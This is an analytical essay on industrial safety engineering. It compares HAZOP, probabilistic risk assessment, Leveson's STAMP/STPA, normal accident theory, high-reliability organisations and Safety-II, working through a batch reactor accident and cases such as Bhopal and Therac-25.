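Traditional safety engineers looked for more than broken parts, although critics sometimes write as if they didn't. One of their methods is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed decades ago. As Teikari describes it, a team divides a plant into sections and combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" with parameters such as "flow" and "temperature" to get deviations such as "less flow". For each deviation, the team asks what it would lead to, what could cause it and which safeguards exist, and then recommends changes if the safeguards aren't good enough. The cause can be anything, including a computer that is working exactly as specified.

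The team that studied the batch reactor in this way treated the computer as a black box. Later versions of the method also cover the program inside it. Engineers in South Korea who were developing a digital system to shut down nuclear reactors checked its program block by block, and one question on their checklist was what happens when an unexpected input signal arrives. Asking that about the batch reactor's program would have led the team straight to the blanket instruction.

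The Korean project also shows that engineers can combine methods. Its engineers used FMEA to find the hazards that software could contribute to, HAZOP to find weak areas in the program, and fault trees to trace the errors in those areas. In one block, they found that the program dealt with an impossible sensor reading only after finishing all its other calculations. This didn't endanger the reactor, but they suggested handling the reading earlier. The work takes a lot of time and an experienced team, so a company must still decide which programs to analyze this way.

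No one attached probabilities to the software in those trees. Teikari explains that a program is deterministic, so it is either correct or incorrect, and engineers who knew that part of it was wrong would fix it. That is a good reason not to give a program a failure rate like a pump's, but it doesn't quite rule out probabilities, because the inputs may still arrive at random. The batch reactor's program would have responded the same way each time a given situation occurred, but how often that situation occurred depended on when signals came in.

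### Leveson's case against the numbers

Leveson's first objection to probabilistic risk assessment is that it can treat related failures as independent. In 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India. The vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit, which might have limited the disaster, were all out of operation at the same time. If each were out of order a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all four would be out together one ten-thousandth of the time. Leveson thinks an analyst would probably have dismissed this as a remote coincidence, but the same engineering and management decisions led to all four outages.

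The beta factor is a partial answer. Analysts look for common causes, and Apostolakis credits quantitative assessment with showing their importance. But analysts normally apply the beta factor to identical components, such as a pair of pumps, and estimate it from records of how such components have failed together. The equipment at Bhopal was of four different kinds, and the common factor was the company that ran it. There is no obvious set of records from which to calculate how management affects equipment as different as a scrubber and a refrigerator.

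Leveson's second objection concerns design errors. An American Air Force system had a relief valve to prevent excess pressure, and a backup valve for the operator to open if the first one didn't work. One day the operator gave the command to open the first valve. The indicator lights came on, so the operator didn't open the backup, and the system exploded. The first valve had not opened, but the designers had wired the lights to show only that power was reaching it. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it didn't cover the wiring. Leveson says that nobody could have quantified the chance of such a mistake, and that anyone who had noticed it should have corrected it instead of giving it a probability.

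She makes the same argument about software, complicated human decisions and the culture of an organisation. Analysts either leave these out, because they don't know how to obtain a failure probability, or make up a number. She thinks the greatest danger is that people will trust the result and stop looking for design flaws.

"Fix it instead of measuring it" is good advice about the indicator lights, which would have been cheap to rewire, but it is less helpful to a company with 300 old control programs and only enough engineers to examine 20 of them this year. Those engineers need to estimate where a mistake is most likely and where it would do most harm. Even a rough estimate would be better than examining the programs in an arbitrary order.

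Apostolakis concedes to the critics that quantitative assessments handle software, safety culture, design errors and crews' mistakes during an accident badly or not at all. He praises his colleagues for not rushing to give software failure rates "based on dubious assumptions", and would rather rely on extensive testing and on using several different programs for the same task. He argues that decisions should be "risk-informed, not risk-based", so engineers keep their traditional safety requirements and treat the calculation as one more input. He also wants independent experts to review every assessment before anyone acts on it.

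This is a sensible way to use the method, but it weakens the claim that the method measures risk. If the calculation excludes software, culture and design errors, it gives only the risk from everything else. A manager who compares the result with an acceptable level, or uses it to relax a requirement, should remember these exclusions.

The space shuttle shows how much the quality of a risk assessment matters. Critics often cite old studies that put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights, which would have made even one loss very unlikely. By 2003 NASA had lost two in 113 flights, or about one in 57. Apostolakis answers with an early quantitative assessment that gave a range of one in 230 to one in 76, which he considers the right order of magnitude. The actual rate was slightly higher than that range, but two losses were unsurprising, since at one in 76 NASA could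 have expected about one and a half. NASA's managers could have learned from the better study that the shuttle was very dangerous, although Apostolakis says the agency did little or nothing with such numbers.

Engineers in the oil industry also complain that risk assessments don't keep up with daily changes at a site. As a result, according to JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations*, a company can end up managing risks on paper that don't match the actual ones. In the pump example, if a mechanic has taken one pump apart for repair, the chance of losing both is the chance that the other one fails, 0.001, about twenty times the figure in the assessment.

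### Likelihood without false precision

Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger in Norway, criticises Leveson from another direction. She had been arguing with Erik Hollnagel, a safety scientist who thinks people should pay more attention to what goes right at work. Hollnagel calls this Safety-II and contrasts it with Safety-I, the effort to stop things going wrong. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replied that Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years, and proposed a systems approach of her own. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, objects that the literature on all three approaches deals with risk only "to a limited degree". Aven argues that people need the concept of risk to understand the approaches, judge whether they are suitable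 and apply them.

Aven expanded on this in a podcast from the University of Stavanger (2025). He agrees with Leveson that preventing aircraft crashes matters more than whether passengers enjoy the flight. But he holds that nobody can define safety without dealing with uncertainty, and therefore with risk. Leveson's definition of a hazard considers the worst conditions in the environment, however rare. From a list of such hazards, a company can learn what it must prevent, but not which hazard is most likely to arise. Aven thinks people have to judge likelihoods even when they know little, because nobody can spend enormous sums on everything.

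Risk estimates don't have to be more precise than the evidence allows. Aven wants every judgement of likelihood to come with a judgement of how strong the evidence is, and accepts ranges or plain words where a single number would be arbitrary. Commercial flying counts as safe because the death rate is low and there is plenty of relevant data. But an analyst can also judge a scenario unlikely, say below 1%, when the evidence is weak and depends on assumptions open to question.

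Some of this responds to the belief that no one can fully predict or control a complex system, which Aven and Ylönen's *A risk interpretation of sociotechnical safety perspectives* lists as typical of socio-technical thinking. Aven accepts that surprises cannot be quantified, but still counts them as part of risk. He recommends examining an assessment's assumptions and asking what would happen if they were wrong. He also warns against overdoing this, since people who think constantly about unforeseen disasters may never do anything useful.

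This approach would have suited the batch reactor. An analyst could have written that both pumps were very unlikely to fail together, with good test data for each pump and weaker evidence for the 5% of failures they share. The analyst might have added that the computer seemed unlikely to do anything dangerous, but that the evidence for this was very weak because nobody on the team knew what it would do when an alarm went off. Even without a probability, it is clear that the company should worry more about the computer. The week spent reading the computer's instructions would therefore have been the most useful option on the list.

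## Leveson's view: safety as the control of hazards

An engineer reviewing the reactor computer's program needs something to compare it with other than its specification, which the program met. Leveson would have the engineer first work out what must always be true of the reactor for it to be safe, and then check whether the program, the operators and the managers together keep it true. She calls her explanation of accidents STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and the procedure based on it STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

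### Three kinds of system

Both rest on systems theory, which biologists, engineers and others developed in the first half of the twentieth century to deal with systems they could not understand by studying the parts separately or by using averages. Leveson distinguishes three kinds of system.

If a system has organised simplicity, an analyst can take it apart, study the pieces and combine the results. For example, a crane operator can find the weight of a reactor by adding up the weights of its parts. This method works as long as each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, the parts form no feedback loops, and their interactions are simple enough to examine two parts at a time.

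A system with unorganised complexity has too many parts to follow individually, but they behave randomly enough to be described by averages. A physicist can calculate the pressure in a tank of gas without following every molecule. Likewise, a company with 10,000 similar valves can predict roughly how many will stick next year without knowing which ones.

Neither approach works for systems with organised complexity, because their parts interact too much to be studied separately and are too structured to be described by averages. Leveson puts software, living things and societies in this category, along with many of the machines engineers have built since the Second World War. At Bhopal, for example, the average outage rate of each safety device would have misled an analyst, because one company's decisions linked all four outages.

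A chemical plant fits all three categories at once. Its weight is the sum of its parts' weights and its valves stick at a predictable rate, but what happens when a fault signal arrives halfway through a batch depends on how the parts interact. Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept in the *STPA Handbook* that analysing parts separately still works for some properties of modern systems. The categories are therefore better applied to questions about a system than to the system itself. Leveson's argument requires safety to be a question of the third kind, about how the parts interact, and not everyone agrees that it is.

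### Control as constraint

Systems theorists also think of a system as a hierarchy in which each level limits what the level below can do. If we treat each of the reactor's two valves as either open or shut, the pair has four combinations. A rule that the catalyst valve must not be open while the water valve is shut removes one of them. Each valve can still be open or shut, so the rule exists only at the level of the pair.

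Leveson adopts the systems theorist Peter Checkland's view that control always involves a higher level imposing such constraints on a lower one. In her view, accidents come from inadequate control. They happen when a broken part, an outside disturbance or an interaction between sound parts violates a safety constraint that the system does not enforce well enough.

This is why she uses "control" for so many different things. A mechanical interlock could enforce the rule about the valves. So could a program, an operator with a good procedure, a manager who won't approve the program until someone has tested it against the rule, or a regulator who requires interlocks on all such reactors. A culture in which a junior technician feels free to object to a bad instruction would also help. Leveson even includes self-interest. She mentions one explanation of the financial crisis, that investment bankers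 had personal reasons to limit risk until their banks sold shares to the public, after which much of the risk fell on shareholders who had little power over the bankers.

Some controls, which Leveson calls passive, work just by being there. On old railways, a weight pulled the signal arm to "stop" if the cable broke. An electrician can run the circuit for a high-voltage outlet through the door that covers it, so that opening the door cuts the power. An active control for the same outlet would need a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to interpret the signal and cut the power before anyone touched the metal. Active controls are more flexible, often weigh less and can work over long distances, but they involve more steps that can go wrong.

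Leveson thinks that physical limits used to protect designers from their own mistakes. A machine made of rods and gears could do only so many things, and its designers could think most of them through. Software removes many of those limits. The designers of the batch reactor could have fitted an interlock that kept the catalyst valve shut while the water valve was shut. Instead, they left the order of the valves to a program, which could operate them in almost any way, including stopping partway through the sequence.

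If "control" is defined broadly enough to include every barrier, habit and law, then every accident involves inadequate control by definition, and no accident could be evidence against the theory. It is fairer to judge STAMP by whether it helps people find things worth fixing.

### From the legislature to the valve

Leveson calls the arrangement of controllers the safety control structure. At each level, people or machines constrain the level below and receive feedback about it. The version below simplifies her general model of a regulated industry and covers only the operation of a plant.

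| Level | How it constrains the level below | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, news of accidents |
| Regulators, courts, insurers, unions | Regulations, standards, certificates, penalties | Incident reports, whistleblowers |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, money and staff | Operations reports |
| Operations management | Work instructions and procedures | Problem reports, audits, requests for changes |
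| Operators and computers | Commands to valves and other equipment | Readings from sensors |

A second hierarchy, for development, runs beside this one. It has the same legislature and regulators at the top, but its lower levels are project managers, designers and the people who build and test the equipment. The two hierarchies have to exchange information. The makers of an aircraft, for instance, must tell airlines how they assumed crews would fly and maintain it, and the airlines must report back when those assumptions prove wrong.

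A line of authority in this structure doesn't guarantee that people will obey. Leveson and Thomas note that air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, but a pilot may disregard an instruction to save the aircraft, and the system's designers should want that. An analyst therefore has to consider what would happen if people ignored an instruction, misheard it or never received it. Leveson also doesn't think that control requires strict management or even government regulation. She would rather companies took responsibility for safety, since they directly control design and operation, and the government stepped in if they can't or won't.

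Feedback takes longer at higher levels. A sensor may report within a second, while a new industry standard may take years. One remedy is to let lower levels act without waiting for higher ones. In Leveson's model of the public water supply in Ontario, the local utility can measure the chlorine left in the water, which gives a quick sign of possible contamination. Laboratory samples are more accurate but slower, so the utility needs both.

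The structure can also decay when one part changes and another doesn't. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had new radios that resisted jamming, and the helicopters' older radios couldn't pick up their transmissions. The Air Force had given the F-15 pilots a list of friendly aircraft for which they should switch to the ordinary radio mode, but the list left out the Black Hawks. For this safety measure to work, someone only had to add the Black Hawks to the list when the radios changed.

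### False models and unsafe commands

Every controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and a model of the process it controls. A thermostat's model may be two numbers, the current temperature and the desired one. A refinery manager's model must include the condition of the safety equipment, how well trained the staff are and whether they follow the procedures. The head of an oil company needs a less detailed model of each refinery, but one that covers all of them. Leveson uses the term "process model" for all of these, whether they are in a computer's memory or a person's head.

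A command that is right according to the model can be disastrous if the model is wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who was helping to ferry missiles. As part of a planned test, the pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed the plan and the software had done what its designers intended, but the pilot's model of the aircraft didn't include the software's ability to switch missiles.

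Leveson sorts unsafe control actions into four types:

- **A controller doesn't give a command that safety requires.** On some aircraft, software disables the thrust reversers, which slow the plane after landing, until sensors show that it is on the ground. On one very wet runway the wheels skimmed over the water and did not spin as expected. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.
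- **A controller gives an unsafe command.** The Navy pilot's order to fire was one.
- **A controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.** An operator might open a reactor's catalyst valve before its water valve.
- **A controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long.** An automatic brake might release before a plane has slowed to taxiing speed.

A correct command can also fail to take effect if a wire comes loose or a valve sticks. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a separate way for an accident to happen. STPA therefore includes much of what reliability engineers study, such as worn-out valves and failed sensors, as one group of causes among several.

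### STPA on the batch reactor

STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that could cause them. The published STPA analyses of the reactor cover only parts of this process, so some of the analysis below is this report's own.

**Losses, hazards and constraints.** John Thomas of MIT, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, uses a similar reactor as a teaching exercise in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*. He lists two losses (deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss) and two hazards (the reactor releases a toxic chemical, and the reactor cannot make its product). The company could avoid the first hazard by never running the reactor, but that would guarantee the second, so listing both keeps the conflict in view. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson defines the hazard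 a step earlier, as catalyst in the reactor while no water is flowing through the condenser.

Analysts get a safety constraint by turning the hazard around. The designers begin with the requirement that the temperature must stay below some limit. They decide to remove the heat with a condenser, which creates a new constraint:

Catalyst enters the reactor ⇒ water is flowing through the condenser

Then they decide to let software operate the valves, and the constraint becomes an instruction a programmer can use: the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open. Each design decision turns a general constraint into a more specific one for some component.

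Some water was flowing on the day of the accident, so the water valve must have been at least partly open, and the computer may well have satisfied that last instruction. Leveson's later version is stricter and requires the water valve to be *fully* open before the catalyst valve opens. A program that followed it would have prevented the release, because it would not have added any catalyst until the water reached its full rate.

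The matching rule for the end of the process is that the catalyst valve must be fully closed before the water valve closes. A program could follow this rule and still create the hazard by shutting off the water a second later, while catalyst remains in the reactor. The hazard depends on what is in the reactor, which the rule doesn't address. A better constraint would require enough cooling for as long as the reaction can produce dangerous heat. The company would then need a way to tell when that danger has passed, perhaps from the temperature.

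A simple drawing of the control structure has the operators at the top, the computer below them and the two valves at the bottom. Commands go down, and alarms and readings come back up. Even this drawing raises useful questions. Does the computer receive a measurement of the water flow, or does the program treat a valve as moved once it has sent the command? Can the operators increase the water flow themselves, and can they see from the control room that they need to?

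**Unsafe control actions.** The computer can open or close each valve, which makes four commands. Leveson checks each command against the four types. X is a number of seconds that the engineers have to work out.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | While catalyst valve is open | | More than X seconds after catalyst valve opens | Before valve is fully open |
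| Close water | | While catalyst valve is open | Before catalyst valve closes | |
| Open catalyst | | While water valve is not open | More than X seconds before water valve opens | |
| Close catalyst | When water valve is closed | | More than X seconds after water valve closes | Before valve is fully closed |

The top right-hand cell describes what happened in the accident, when the computer began to open the water valve and stopped before it was fully open. An analyst could have filled in that cell by combining one of the commands with one of the types, without knowing anything about gearboxes or false oil signals. But Leveson made the table long after the accident, so it doesn't prove that a team working beforehand would have taken the cell seriously.

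**Causal scenarios.** The analysts now ask why the computer might stop opening the water valve too soon, or why the valve might not open although the command was right. Leveson and Thomas's categories of causes suggest at least these:

- The computer loses power. A spring that opens the water valve when the power goes would deal with this.
- The computer's instructions tell it to stop. The programmers would have to change the instructions.
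- The process model is wrong, because a sensor shows the valve as fully open when it isn't. A meter that measures the flow of water would be better evidence than the position of the valve.
- An operator orders the computer to hold everything still. Better training or displays might help, or the program could refuse the order while the water is low.
- The computer sends the right command but the valve sticks. The company could maintain the valve more often or fit a second one.

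The second was the real cause. An engineer who already had the constraint in writing when reading the blanket instruction would see that the two conflict, because a fault signal could arrive while the water was still low and the instruction would keep it low.

Leveson usually explains accidents like this by a false process model. The more important false model here was held by the people who instructed the computer to leave the valves alone whatever their position. The explanation fits the computer itself poorly. Its model of the gearbox was wrong, but even a perfectly accurate model of the valves would not have helped, because it would still have followed that instruction.

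### The programmers and their managers

Leveson applies the same analysis to the people who develop a system. The accounts of the reactor contain little about how the company was organised, but enough to show how the analysis would work.

The engineers who told the programmers what the computer should do were controllers in Leveson's sense. Their commands were software requirements, which could be unsafe in the same four ways. The engineers might never give the programmers the constraint on catalyst and water. They might give a dangerous requirement, such as the blanket instruction. They might send the constraint after the program was finished, when changing it would be expensive. Or they might give the constraint at first but later stop passing it on, so that it was lost when someone rewrote the program five years later.

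In a batch reactor, the heat can keep rising while every valve stays still. The person who wrote the blanket instruction presumably assumed that a plant stays as it is when its controls don't move, which is roughly true of a process that runs steadily. The software correctly carried out an instruction that was based on a wrong model of the chemistry.

Tests of the software wouldn't have exposed the mistake. A tester who sent a false fault signal would have seen the controls freeze and the alarm sound, as the specification required, and recorded a pass. The company also had feedback from its hazard and operability study, but the study team had treated the computer as a black box. Different groups understood the chemistry and the program, and it seems nobody had the job of checking one against the other.

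Leveson describes a similar mistake in her account of the loss of a Milstar military satellite. A typing error got into the data that the software used to control the rocket's attitude. Each group of developers thought another group was testing the software with the real data, but nobody was.

At the reactor, the managers' job was to give someone the responsibility, time and authority to enforce the constraint. They could have required the hazard study to cover the program's response to every alarm, and the engineers to record their assumptions, so that a later programmer would know why the water had to come first. Leveson would also examine the standards and regulations that the managers worked under. There is usually less evidence about causes at these higher levels. The instruction plainly caused the release, and a better study would likely have caught it, but the published accounts give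 no reason to think that a different law would have made any difference.

### Eliminate, reduce, limit

Once a company knows how a hazard could arise, it has to choose a response. Safety engineers have an order of preference, which Leveson explains with a hospital example. Patients may have separate tubes for medicine, oxygen and liquid food, and if they all have the same connectors, a tired nurse can attach a tube to the wrong place.

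The best solution is to eliminate the hazard by giving each kind of tube a connector that won't fit the others. Aircraft builders do something similar with wiring. If that is impossible or costs too much, the hospital can try to make wrong connections rarer through rules and training. As a last resort, it can limit the damage by making sure someone notices and undoes a wrong connection before the patient is seriously harmed. Leveson says it is usually safest to combine prevention with a way to recover, since prevention may fail.

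Universal connectors are cheaper and more convenient, so hospitals have a reason to prefer rules and training to non-universal connectors. Leveson thinks this may be a false economy, because the remaining accidents may cost more than non-universal connectors would have.

Eliminating a hazard removes only the hazard as someone has described it. With special connectors, a nurse can't attach a feeding tube to a drip, but can still put the wrong medicine into the right tube. Removing one hazard can also create another. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out, and in the Germanwings crash the copilot used the lock to keep the captain out before flying into a mountain. Leveson still thinks the locks are right, because attackers are a much more likely danger than suicidal pilots. Her reasoning is sensible, but it relies on the kind of judgement about likelihood that Aven says nobody can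 avoid.

The company might eliminate the batch reactor's hazard by finding a reaction that can't produce enough heat to be dangerous, or by making the product in quantities too small to overheat. It could reduce the hazard with an interlock and a better program. It could limit the damage by connecting the relief valve to a tank, so that a release wouldn't reach the open air. Nothing on the original list of purchases would have eliminated the hazard, although eliminating it might have been the cheapest option if someone had thought of it before the company built the plant.

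### Safety-III

In recent work, Leveson calls these ideas Safety-III, mainly to distinguish them from Hollnagel's Safety-II. In a paper on healthcare, she gives Safety-III the same goal as ordinary safety engineering, which is to eliminate, reduce or control hazards. The new parts are mostly its theory of causes and its tools.

Leveson now says that systems theory should add to the study of components and the use of statistics, not replace them. People still need to know how each part behaves. This position is milder than the one in *Engineering a Safer World*, where she called for a "paradigm change". She remains hostile to some of the older tools, though, and is surprised that hospitals are taking up FMEA when, according to her, other industries are phasing it out.

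The milder version is easier to defend. An analyst who uses STPA on the reactor will write down that the water valve might stick. To decide whether a second valve is worth the money, the company still has to know how often valves stick, which it will learn from the people who test them. The company can use STPA to identify which questions about the valve matter and then use reliability data to answer some of them.

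Safety-III also excludes the idea of a root cause. Leveson describes a real case in which a nurse didn't give a patient a medicine needed before an operation. A conventional investigation might have stopped at blaming the nurse, which would have left the next nurse in the same position. The first nurse had left out the medicine in similar cases without harm to any patient, and hadn't been told that this new kind of operation required it. The electronic record didn't show who was responsible for giving it, and the doctor was confused about this too. Everyone assumed that someone else was giving it, and no procedure required anyone to check. The medicine had been missed three times before the hospital investigated with Leveson's methods.

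People can often rescue a system from a situation that its designers got wrong, but Leveson says that the design has to make this possible. Operators need accurate information about the hazard, early enough to act on it, and some way to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, and without power the trained operators who tried to respond had neither working instruments nor the controls they needed. The operators of the batch reactor may have been able to turn up the water by hand, but they didn't learn in time that this was necessary, because they were responding to an alarm about the gearbox.

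### Hazards that nobody foresaw

For STPA to work, the people involved must be able to agree on which losses matter and to name the hazards that lead to them. Leveson and Thomas offer criteria, a template and lists of common mistakes to help, but people still have to know the system well enough to think of the hazards. The drawing of the control structure must also be close enough to how people actually work. Analysts must ignore likelihood while they look for unsafe actions. Leveson and Thomas tell them to assume the worst conditions and to list an action as unsafe even when a backup exists, since the backup may not work. This keeps people from dismissing a danger too early, but it can produce a long list. Analysts can rank the items by the severity of the losses, though not by likelihood.

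The most serious doubt is whether designers can foresee enough. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. They probably are, in the sense that a command is either missing or present, and one that is present can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. But the proof doesn't show that designers have thought of all the circumstances in which a command would be unsafe, which is the hard part.

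It does not extend to the causes either. Thomas has since worked on a more formal way of writing scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) aims, among other things, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps in a finished analysis. These aims suggest that the last step still depends on the analyst's skill and imagination.

Avi Harel, a specialist in human factors, argues in *STPD* (2026) that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios while they are designing a system, and that this no longer holds for systems that keep changing in use. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of components. A plant with 20 components that can each be in two states has 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and ten more components bring the total to over a billion, which is more than any team can examine.

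Leveson's method partly solves this problem, because the team only has to foresee the hazard, which is much easier than foreseeing all of its causes. Whether the reactor is in danger depends mostly on the catalyst and the cooling, and other components matter only if they can affect one of these. An interlock on the catalyst valve would enforce the constraint whichever signal set off the blanket instruction.

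Analysts still have to foresee the hazard, and conditions may change after they have finished. In Leveson's example, the first analysts of the heart pacemaker assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began to fit pacemakers to children, someone had to check whether the analysis still applied. Such a check happens only if the analysts wrote down their assumptions and somebody is watching for changes.

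Harel proposes that the system do some of the monitoring itself. Engineers would define a limited number of normal scenarios, and the system would check during operation whether all its parts were following the same one. If it could not identify the current scenario, it would switch to a safe mode that allowed only cautious actions. Harel's example is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Someone had changed the battery in a GPS unit, which reset the unit and made it supply its own coordinates instead of the target's. Every part worked, but the unit was in navigation mode while its users were directing an attack.

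A check of this kind might well have caught the error at Kandahar. It is less reassuring for the batch reactor, which already had something like a safe mode. When the computer received a signal that something was wrong, it changed nothing, which its designers must have thought was the most cautious response. To design a better safe mode, they would have had to know that a batch reactor needs more cooling as the reaction speeds up, and they could have learned that only by analysing the hazard beforehand. Harel also concedes that the extra checks make a system more complicated and harder to verify.

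Leveson admits that designing for unforeseen events may not always be possible, and that people's ability to cope with them will always be limited. Engineers can extend that ability by giving operators a clear view of the system's state and some general means of changing it. At the reactor, a large temperature display and a switch for full cooling water might have been enough, even if no one had thought about the oil in the gearbox.

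## Sociological views: whether organisations can be controlled

A temperature display and a switch for full cooling water would have helped the operators of the batch reactor only if they looked at the display and felt free to use the switch. Whether they did would depend on how the company had trained them, what it rewarded, and how managers had treated the last person who delayed production. Leveson counts all of this as part of the safety control structure, which she thinks people can design. Three other schools of thought also treat machines, people and organisations as one system, but they disagree with her about how much anyone can control it and from where.

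### Perrow and normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory rests on two properties of systems, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines before disputing Perrow's conclusion. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if its parts depend on one another so closely that trouble in one soon spreads to the rest.

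People can usually cope with one of these properties. When one machine on an assembly line stops, the others soon stop too, but anyone can see which machine caused the stoppage. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but there is usually time to sort them out. Perrow thought that no organisation could run a system with both properties safely in the long run, because it would need two incompatible kinds of control. Haavik (2021) explains in *Debates and politics in safety science* that tight coupling calls for central control, because the steps must follow a fixed order and there is little room to improvise. Complex interactions call for decentralised control.

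Adding safety devices may make a system less safe, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. Engineers had installed zirconium in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 a piece of it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

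The batch reactor fits this theory quite well. A signal about a gearbox unexpectedly affected the cooling, and the reaction continued before the operators could work out why. But a simple interlock on the catalyst valve would have broken the connection. This illustrates Leveson's main reply to Perrow, that designers largely choose how complex and how tightly coupled a system will be. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Designers can also limit harm without foreseeing every accident, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it could sink.

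*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) also compares Perrow's classification with accident records. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. He put manufacturing among the least dangerous systems, though refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred the degree of coupling partly from how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular.

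These are good objections to the classification, but weaker ones to the claim that accidents are inevitable. Suppose an industry has 400 plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. A plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of ever having one, so most managers will retire believing that their methods work, but the industry will average 16 accidents over those 40 years. Whether 16 is too many depends on how severe each one is and what benefits the plants provide. Dulac and colleagues agree that engineers can't settle that question, because it is partly moral and political.

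They also concede that companies build tightly coupled systems because these often do more and waste less. Leveson shows that safer designs are usually possible. Someone who agrees with Perrow can accept that and still doubt that companies will pay for such designs.

### Authority near the front line

In the 1980s and 1990s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other high-reliability theorists studied organisations that seemed to have avoided Perrow's problem. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids had few disasters despite obvious dangers. The researchers found that people there worried about small anomalies, distrusted simple explanations and deferred to whoever knew most about a problem, whatever their rank. On a carrier, at least three people share control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a plane as it lands, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can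 abort a landing.

They answer Perrow's dilemma by arguing that an organisation can change how it works to suit the situation. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later account of this research, describes different authority structures for normal, busy and emergency periods. Leaders decide centrally what everyone should know and care about so that they can trust people on the spot to make decisions.

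Leveson objects that high reliability is not the same as safety. She reads these theorists as assuming that there will be no accidents if every person and component performs reliably, and the batch reactor is a counterexample. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Roberts selected organisations for their safety records, even though she called them highly reliable. But her criterion was too easy to meet. She asked how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and didn't, and counted it as highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues point out that a dangerous activity could go wrong at any second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so an organisation could have a disaster every day and still qualify. They prefer to compare accident rates for particular activities, and on that measure carrier landings do fairly badly.

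A more serious objection is that the theorists picked easy cases. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work, which changed little. The theorists watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather. Sailors could intervene in a landing only by aborting it, which is nearly always the safe choice because there is little other traffic over the sea. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The pilots could not see enough of the system to know of this danger, so Leveson and colleagues want the airport to change its procedures or its runways.

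This suggests a fairly good rule for companies. Anyone should be able to stop an activity if stopping it is safe whatever else is going on. For example, any operator at the batch reactor could have had the power to stop adding catalyst, but not to stop the cooling water.

In her paper on healthcare, Leveson goes further and writes that some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years happened in organisations that followed high-reliability principles "religiously". She cites the reports on Texas City and on Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in 2010. Texas City is an odd choice, because the culture she describes there was close to the opposite of those principles. BP may have adopted the language without the habits. If so, the accident does not show that the habits fail, but the theory has a practical weakness, because managers may not know whether they have the habits.

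### Learning from work that goes well

Hollnagel's Safety-II defines safety as a system's "ability to succeed under varying conditions" (quoted in Haavik). No set of instructions fits every situation, so people constantly adjust what they do, and the adjustments usually work. Hollnagel thinks accidents come from the same kind of adjustment as successes. An investigator should therefore first describe how the work normally succeeds, and then ask how ordinary variation could have led to a loss of control.

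Leveson's first complaint is that "things going right" is too vague to design for. Hospital patients enjoying their meals counts as things going right, but it has nothing to do with safety. An engineer can design for the requirement that toxic chemicals must stay inside the plant, but not for the requirement that more things should go right. She is correct, and the definition is hard to fix without losing what is distinctive about it. Haavik cites critics who have noticed that once somebody specifies which successes count, Safety-II turns back into Safety-I.

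She also denies that prevention was ever merely reactive. Hospitals, for example, sterilise their instruments without waiting for an infection. Her view gets some support from Hollnagel's own summary of Safety-I, in which people respond when something happens "or is categorised as an unacceptable risk", since acting on a risk before it has hurt anyone is prevention. Haavik remarks that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label Safety-I.

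Leveson's remaining complaint is that people learn the wrong things from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. Someone who skips a step and sees no harm will conclude that the step is unnecessary. The engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that people in search of efficiency drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour, and Leveson adds that they usually discover the boundary only by crossing it.

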